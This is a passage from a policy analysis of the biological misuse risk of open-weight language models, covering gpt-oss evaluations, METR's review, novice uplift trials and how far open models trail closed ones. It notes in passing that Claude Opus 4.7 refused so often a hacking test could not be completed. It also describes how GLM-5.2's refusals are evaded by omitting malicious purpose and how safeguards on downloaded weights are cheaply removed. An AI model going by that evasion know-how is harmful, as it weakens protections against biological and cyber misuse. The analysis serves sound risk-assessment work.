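Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. The decision mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of the four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The new, unpublished TroubleshootingBench gives a similar result, which makes OpenAI's position easier to defend.

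The third would have scored what a misuser could do with a closed and an open model together. Someone might put most questions to a strong closed model and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI told the reviewers who suggested this that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. OpenAI was probably right about its tests, but the danger of combining models remains unmeasured.

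METR alone made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers that OpenAI fully addressed five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI described its decision as holistic, based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them, or how it had recorded them.

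It is reasonable to use judgement in such decisions, since no single score captures the danger. But secret thresholds are a problem if small increases in risk can add up. A limit restrains a series of releases only if it stays the same, and outsiders can't check that when they don't know what it was. METR suggests that a developer could publish its thresholds, or show them to outside reviewers, before each round of testing, even if it sometimes has to update them for new tests.

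The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study from a passage on the criteria for High.

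### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt had earlier made a broader estimate of deaths from open models. When gpt-oss was released, he said that the outside review was good and the experts were well chosen. He also agreed that the tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models.

He did not accept that they ruled out High. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect deserve that label, and a 35% chance for o3. Given those figures, showing that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 is only modestly reassuring. He thought OpenAI's effort to bring out the model's full ability was reasonable but low to moderate. He also thought the overall level of risk mattered more than the comparison with rivals for avoiding a race to the bottom.

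Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, though he thought it would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research. He added that the toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models, or if the others were always at least as careful as OpenAI. His estimate therefore counts only the deaths this release would add, and it is low partly because other developers were already publishing similar models.

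### The 2026 version and later releases

In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". When they published the paper again at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, they changed this to say that the results "led us to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is ..." (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026).

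The two sentences make different claims, though the change may only be editing for an academic audience. The first sentence is about how OpenAI reached a decision, in which the tests were one consideration. The second is about harm in the world, but the tests measured only scores.

The researchers hoped worst-case fine-tuning would guide later open releases. The 2026 abstract describes only gpt-oss, so it offers no evidence that OpenAI has used the method on another open model. A repeat would be more informative than the first test if OpenAI kept the same questions and included both gpt-oss and the newest rival models, because the results would show how much open models had changed since August 2025.

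## Whether higher test scores make novices more capable

OpenAI's case for gpt-oss relies almost entirely on how models answered written questions. But a person with a good model may still ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer, or spoil an experiment while following a correct answer. Two studies published in 2026 tested people instead of models. In one, novices working in a laboratory completed a series of tasks no more often with AI than without it. In the other, novices working at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. Many of the same models were available in both studies, so the results must differ mostly because the tasks and the people did.

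### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off.

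The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody assembled anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

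Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
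| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, and that difference is significant. The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner. The effect on cell culture is probably real, but the researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, so one could appear significant by chance.

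Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

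The same model estimates that AI made success at the three core tasks together 1.32 times as likely (0.69–2.35). Multiplying the 1.42 estimate across the three tasks would give almost a threefold increase. The combined estimate is probably lower because the help was uneven, with no improvement in cloning.

The AI group also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. The result mainly suggests that AI helped people get started.

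The people who completed everything were also unusual. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If the two skills were unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with or without AI. The most capable people tend to pass every stage, so multiplying the average chance of success at each stage underestimates how many people complete them all. These people matter most to the risk, and nine completions are far too few to tell whether AI helps them.

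### Why the models helped so little

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Tacit knowledge is one explanation, but it doesn't fit the results by task very well. It includes things like what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, which a video can show but text conveys badly. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard for this reason, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it, and it showed the clearest sign of help from AI. Cloning depended more on choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which a model can describe in words, but the AI group had no advantage in that task. Hong and colleagues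 found that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The main illustration compares a mid-2025 model, which recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of assembling them, with a 2026 model that gets both right. A chart shows the accuracy of advice rising between the two dates.

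The reason novices failed affects how long the trial's result will hold. A better chatbot would remove the obstacle if they failed because the chatbot was wrong, but it would change little if they failed because text cannot teach manual skill. The transcripts point at least partly to bad advice, which suggests that the 2025 result is a poor guide to later models. But the accuracy of advice measures only the model, and a novice must also recognise good advice and carry it out. The transcripts cannot show how many of the people who failed at cloning would have succeeded with correct advice.

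### The computer-based study

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that don't require a laboratory. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks involving coding or virology. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

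Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. But the models alone often did better than novices using them.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with the help of several chatbots, objects that the headline figure of 4.16 hides a low starting point. It gives the accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got roughly five answers in six wrong. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, not 4.16. The largest gain that Zhang and colleagues report on any single set is about four times, also below 4.16. The overall figure therefore probably comes from a statistical model and not from dividing one average by the other.

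A score of 17% is better than it looks. Many of the questions require picking every correct statement from a list of up to ten, with no partial credit, and expert virologists averaged only about 22% on one of these tests. The gain is large for such tests, but novices still get most questions wrong and may not realize it.

The comparison with experts is harder to trust. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. If the novices had longer than the experts on the same questions, some of their advantage came from the extra time. The novices also knew whether they had AI, and most of those doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but those with only a search engine also had little reason to persist with a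 hard question.

Most of the question results also come from the same ten people. Because they answered many questions, the estimate for those ten is fairly precise, but another ten might have used the models better or worse. Some participants already had experience testing language models and writing prompts.

*Novice Uplift?* also argues that only one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, was plausibly useful for weapons, and that this task gave the noisiest results. The first claim seems too strict, because knowing how to fix a failed virology experiment is useful to an attacker even if the question itself is harmless. For the design task, Zhang and colleagues gave novices in both groups a published paper that explained the underlying method, which probably reduced the difference AI could make.

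The blogger has a better case against another of the study's findings, that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. If most of the questions were innocuous, they should not have triggered the safeguards. The finding also matters little for open-weight models.

### Why the two studies differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. The laboratory trial's interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62 and the computer study's begins at 2.63, although the studies measure different things. A low starting point does not explain the difference either, because the starting points were similar, about 6% in the laboratory and 5% at the computer.

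The most important difference between a question test and laboratory work is probably what counts as success. A novice who knows no biology can score full marks on a test by copying out a model's correct answers. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the step, notice when it fails, work out why, and try again, and one serious mistake can ruin several days of work.

The laboratory also gave the internet group a way to catch up, because practice can provide some of the help that a model gives on written questions. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked over eight weeks, and a beginner who finds a dish of dead cells knows that something went wrong. Someone answering a written question with a search engine gets no such feedback.

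Both studies found that people got less help from the models than the models could provide. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. In the laboratory study, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a precise follow-up question, while novices often cannot. A test made up of questions that experts wrote in technical language does not measure that difficulty.

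Medicine offers a parallel. *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Oxford researchers asked nearly 1,300 people to judge what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. People using language models did no better than people relying on online searches or their own judgement, even though the models score well on tests of medical knowledge. Users often did not know what to tell the model, and the replies mixed good advice with bad.

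So a high score is weak evidence that a novice will succeed. At each release, a developer also faces the question of whether a model that scores higher than the last one helps novices more. Neither study could answer this, because participants chose among several models. In the laboratory trial, they also received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. To learn whether one model helps more than another, researchers would have to give each group a different model.

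### How many people such a trial would need

Suppose researchers compare two groups on the full set of core tasks. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people in each group is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen error rates. If 6% succeed in one group and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the other rate is 8.4%. The bracket comes to 0.133 and the squared difference to 0.000576, which gives about 1,800 people per group. The table applies the formula to other increases from 6%.

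| Success rate in the better group | Ratio to 6% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3 | 110 |
| 12% | 2 | 350 |
| 8.4% | 1.4 | 1,800 |
| 7.2% | 1.2 | 6,700 |
| 6.6% | 1.1 | 26,000 |

Active Site had about 76 people per group, too few to detect even a tripling reliably by this standard. It had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and its groups would have been large enough to detect that gap. The tasks proved harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

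The bottom row matters most for marginal risk. The trial compared AI with the internet, so it measured the combined effect of all the progress in language models up to mid-2025. A single release adds only the latest part of that progress. If AI truly multiplied the success rate by 1.4, and four generations of models had contributed equally, each would have raised it by about 9%. Detecting one such increase would take more than 26,000 people per group, or over 50,000 novices in laboratories, so increases of this size could add up without any trial detecting them.

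The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an article by one of its authors, published by METR. That is about $12,000 per participant. At the same rate, a trial able to detect a 1.4-fold rise would cost about $45 million, and one able to detect a 10% rise would cost about $640 million. The actual costs would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but requiring a trial of 50,000 novices before a release would be impractical at any price.

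Researchers can use fewer participants by testing an easier task. Detecting a 10% relative rise in the success rate for cell culture, where 55% of novices succeed without AI, would take about 1,300 people per group instead of 26,000. Such a trial would still be far larger than any so far, and it would cover only one skill, which many novices can already learn from videos.

Time is an even tighter limit than money. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while the participants were in the laboratory. According to the article in METR, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than cost, and the trial's budget was similar to those of leading biology tests, which it puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The article suggests recruiting participants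 continuously and giving new recruits each model as it appears. That would shorten the wait for a result, but each comparison would still need as many people.

### What developers use instead

Developers rely most on question tests, which are quick enough to run on every model before release. These tests were most informative when models did badly, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to turn a novice into one. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a model with a high score may help novices a lot or very little.

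Grading long answers used to require specialists, but developers increasingly use another model to do it. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a grader at RAND and found that confirming its accuracy would require more rigorous study. Grading errors matter most when two models are close in ability, because a bias towards one model's writing style could be larger than the difference between them.

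Expert review has a different weakness, which is that it shows how useful a model is to experts rather than to novices. A virologist knows what to ask and what to ignore, and might have lost only a few seconds to the mistakes that misled novices in the Active Site trial.

Some developers run small trials in which people plan an attack on paper. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that these gains contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Suppose a trial has five people in each group, and four succeed with AI and two without it. A result at least that favourable to AI would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. Planning trials also don't test laboratory work, where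 the evidence for uplift is weakest.

A small trial can justify extra caution, but it is a much riskier basis for releasing weights, because a trial of ten people will usually find no statistically significant difference even if a real difference exists.

Laboratory trials can also count intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. This gives researchers more successes to compare and shows where people get stuck, but not whether those who got further would ever have finished. An attacker who completes 80% of the work has no weapon, although someone who gets that far in eight weeks might complete the rest in sixteen.

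Comparing a new open model's test scores with its rivals', as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, assumes that a gap of a few points means a similarly small gap in what people can do with them. Nobody has tested that assumption in a laboratory. A ten-point gain might not help novices if it came from questions they never think to ask, while a two-point gain might help many of them if it came from correcting the one error that stopped most of them at cloning.

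Despite these difficulties, human trials increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing frontier models, according to the abstract of a RAND-led paper quoted by Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs such tests.

### What a null result can support

Supporters of open release can reasonably read the Active Site trial as evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little uplift. The conditions favoured the AI group, who had a complete laboratory, paid time, training in the use of AI and models without safety classifiers. They did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and the virus they were working with is simpler to produce than influenza. Even so, about 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks.

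The result surprised specialists. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of participants to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The trial's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, which rules out the 15-point gain they expected. According to the METR article, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

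But the trial does not rule out the ratio they predicted. An increase from 12% to 27% makes success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The ratio matters more for estimating risk, because doubling even a small chance of success doubles the risk if nothing else changes.

The trial was also too small for its null result to be strong evidence on its own. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled those odds or did nothing should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% after learning only that the difference was not significant. This is because a trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it did nothing. For a tripling of the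 odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. The full data justify a slightly larger change, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group.

Walsh (2024) made a similar point about two earlier experiments, by RAND and OpenAI, on whether chatbots help people plan biological misuse. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were too limited to be conclusive, and that researchers should treat them as a chance to design better ones. Active Site's trial was much better, and it has reduced the uncertainty about how much a novice can do without AI, which specialists used to dispute.

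The trial evidence is also out of date, since no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. That exercise tested experts' written plans rather than novices' laboratory work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. According to the METR article, a trial may also underestimate what happens outside it, where people have longer to learn how to use a model and others build tools around it. The trial by Hong and colleagues also tested only novices, and according to the same article, trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder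 to run.

In the trial, mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, and anyone who inferred from the models' test scores that they would was wrong. Defenders of open weights can fairly cite this result for models of that generation, especially gpt-oss, whose fine-tuned version scored about as well on several tests as o3, which the participants could use. The trial gives much less support to a claim that a 2026 model is safe, because wrong advice held novices back in 2025, and developers have been correcting that kind of weakness.

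The METR article proposes running trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use in between. If a trial showed that a closed model needed stronger safeguards, its developer could add them, and a few months of higher risk might be tolerable. The proposal expressly excludes irreversible releases. The developer of an open-weight model would have to wait for the trial before publishing the weights, or rely on a trial of older models.

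## How far successive open releases have raised the baseline

If small increases add up, the best open models of 2026 should be well ahead of those of mid-2025. They are well ahead in general ability, and probably in biology too, but the evidence for biology is weaker because outsiders in 2026 used different tests from those that produced the 2025 scores.

### Leading open releases since May 2025

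The table lists nine open-weight models with the most relevant evidence for each. The first three scores are approximate results from Wallace and colleagues, who ran the models on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test on unpublished laboratory procedures. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The scores on it come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

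The remaining entries describe general or hacking ability. They come from Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), CBS News, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

| Model | Release | Evidence of ability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 18% on TroubleshootingBench | Biology |
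| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 18% on TroubleshootingBench | Biology |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 23% on TroubleshootingBench, 26% after fine-tuning | Biology |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | Ahead of GPT-5 on many reasoning tests | General ability |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Best results of its time at searching and browsing the web | General ability |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By July 2026 | 90% on GPQA Diamond | Science, including biology |
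| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 91% on GPQA Diamond | Science, including biology |
| Kimi K3 | By July 2026 | Ahead of some closed models at rebuilding software, behind the best overall, according to its developer | General ability |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced August 2026 | Close to American models at finding and exploiting security flaws | Hacking |

The rise from 26% to 91% does not show a trend, because the two scores come from different tests, TroubleshootingBench and GPQA Diamond. The three TroubleshootingBench scores can be compared with each other, but with some care, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and web search.

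CAISI ran the same tests on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three closed models. FrontierScience consists of science olympiad problems. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
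| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, the two open models are one point apart. The standard error of that difference is about three points, so either developer would have found no detectable increase if it had used this test to compare the models. But GPQA Diamond is now a poor test for this purpose because every strong model scores above 90%, which leaves little room for improvement. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends heavily on the test, and nobody can infer the gap in biology from a general science score.

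### What developers published about biology

OpenAI published far more about the biological risk of gpt-oss than its competitors did about similar models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on the safeguards of GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for that model. Z.ai did contribute to the general framework by Tse and colleagues, which asks developers of open models to test for severe risks.

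In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. A developer can fall short of these standards and still have tested for biological risk, but the review suggests that few developers test open models in ways that account for how people can use and change them after release.

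Critics can't add up the marginal risks of successive models when developers never estimated them or never released the estimates. Missing evaluations are also a problem for developers, who need to know how dangerous existing models are to show that their own adds little risk. OpenAI dealt with this by testing its rivals' models itself.

In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an early outside assessment of many models. The lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle of three levels, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Failing to rule out a risk is weaker than finding one, but the uncertainty matters more for open models because developers can't control deployment once they publish the weights.

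Some evidence suggests that developers of open models will hold back when they see a danger. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. However, the company was concerned about hacking, and two weeks is a short time for laboratory biology tests, which are slow.

### Two outside tests of GLM-5.2

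SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, The Next Web reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

Of the outside results, this is the most direct evidence that the gap in biology is also small, but it is a rough measure, since "a few months" could mean three or eight. SaferAI's comparison is also with closed models, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 improved on earlier open ones.

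SaferAI's Henry Papadatos drew a different lesson from the same results: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that answers everything may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated. Delangue's example was also a cyberattack, and defenders can respond to those much faster than to a disease.

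CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals separately from its abilities. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than American models, and in more detail. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly by confidently giving useless advice.

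Public jailbreaks did not help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone who used them might get less from the model than someone who simply asked. However, CAISI tested only prompts, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals. The difference from American models therefore matters most for people who would use GLM-5.2 as published, which probably includes many novices.

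SaferAI found no refusals while CAISI found some, possibly because they used different tasks. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose but none that simply told it to work on exploiting a software flaw. Its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, and a misuser can leave out the malicious purpose.

### Why refusals make the gap hard to measure

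Refusals also distort comparisons of ability, more so in biology than in mathematics. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared them with other models. On its test about especially dangerous human pathogens, the older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

Evaluators have two flawed ways to score a closed model that refuses some biology questions. If they count refusals as wrong answers, the closed model looks weak and an open model that answers everything seems to have caught up. If they drop the refused questions from the closed model's score, they compare the two models on different questions, and those the closed model answered may be easier. The best solution is to test closed models with their safeguards off, as OpenAI did with o3, but outsiders can do this only when the developer cooperates.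 Stricter refusals in closed models could therefore explain some of the apparent progress of open models in biology.

### RAND's study of open models

In 2026, a team at RAND led by the molecular biologist Steph Guerra also tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Guerra said in an interview about the study that the models were quite comparable to frontier models in capability, and that their safeguards were cheap to remove.

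Her conclusion is compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. Two models six months apart may both be good enough for most of what a user wants, and they will get similar scores on a test that either can nearly complete. But Guerra described the capabilities in general terms and gave no scores, so her account supports the view that open models are now strong but doesn't show how much they have improved since 2025.

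### How many months open models trail closed ones

The most common measure of open models' progress is how long they take to match closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind since January 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. This estimate is for general capability, not biology.

Four months is probably too short even as a general figure. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the data), so a model can pass while it is still more likely to be behind. AI companies also keep some of their strongest closed models private. Epoch puts the gap at 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. SecureBio was still testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 eight months after GPT-5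 came out, so OpenAI took about twice the four-month figure to make that improvement.

Other testers find similar or slightly longer lags. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Source | What was measured | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | General capability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
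| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| SaferAI | Hacking and biology ability of GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |

The lag between open models and the best closed ones has shrunk. In 2024 Epoch estimated it at 5 to 22 months, a figure that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) repeats, and Zhang cites a later estimate of 6 to 12 months. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These estimates use different methods, which may explain part of the decline.

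People on both sides sometimes treat a steady lag as if it meant a steady level of risk, which is a mistake. Suppose an open model is always as capable as the best closed model was some months earlier. The progress of open models over any period, counted in months of closed-model progress, is then

progress of open models = months elapsed + reduction in the lag

If open models stay four months behind closed ones for a year, they still gain twelve months' worth of progress. If the lag falls from six months to four over that year, they gain fourteen months' worth, and if it falls from twelve to four, they gain twenty. Because open models follow closed ones, the cumulative increase depends mainly on how fast closed models improve.

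A short lag also leaves little time to learn from closed models before open models offer the same capability, which then can't be withdrawn. The Active Site trial took more than a year. If work on it had begun the day a closed model came out, an open model of similar general ability would probably have been available long before there was a result.

### What this suggests about biology

In August 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 on several biology tests and behind it on troubleshooting. In July 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If biology ability kept pace with overall ability, the best open models went from roughly o3's level in biology to roughly GPT-5.2's in ten months.

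That would be an important change under OpenAI's own rules. o3 was below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, but GPT-5.2 came out several months after ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High. An open model may therefore have reached a level at which OpenAI would require safeguards that no developer can enforce on downloaded weights. Critics of the moving baseline predicted this kind of outcome.

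SecureBio's results also suggest that GPT-5.2 was already strong in biology. On a 96-question test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.2 scored 56%, excluding refusals, slightly higher than the later GPT-5.5, which scored 53%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged about 22%, GPT-5.5 scored 52%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. If open models are about four months behind in virology too, they should have reached that score by around August or September 2026.

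The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a model's knowledge of biology improves as fast as its overall ability. GLM-5.2 may owe its overall level to mathematics and coding, which developers have strong commercial reasons to improve, while its knowledge of virology lags further behind. SaferAI's result is evidence against such a lag, but it concerns one model. Someone could check this directly and inexpensively by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 the way OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and giving it the same four tests. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it holds some of the questions privately.

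### Whether gains from different tools combine

Open models built for biology offer one test of whether the gains from separate releases add up. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) cite a count of more than 1,100 biological AI tools released since 2019. Most such tools need an expert operator, so they tested whether seven leading language models, some open and some closed, could replace the expert. All seven could name suitable tools for a given function, and many scored around 80% on such questions, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. In two case studies, the models could often run a tool for a simple design task, though most sometimes failed, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. A better language model can therefore make an older biology tool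 useful to more people even if nobody improves the tool, but the gains combine only partly and unpredictably.

An open language model has an advantage in this role, unrelated to its intelligence, because nobody is in a position to refuse a request when both the model and the biology tool are public. Lee and colleagues found that closed models frequently refused requests for tasks involving viral proteins, or that filters blocked the requests. Neither developer's evaluation would show the combined effect of an open model and a biology tool unless it tested the two together.

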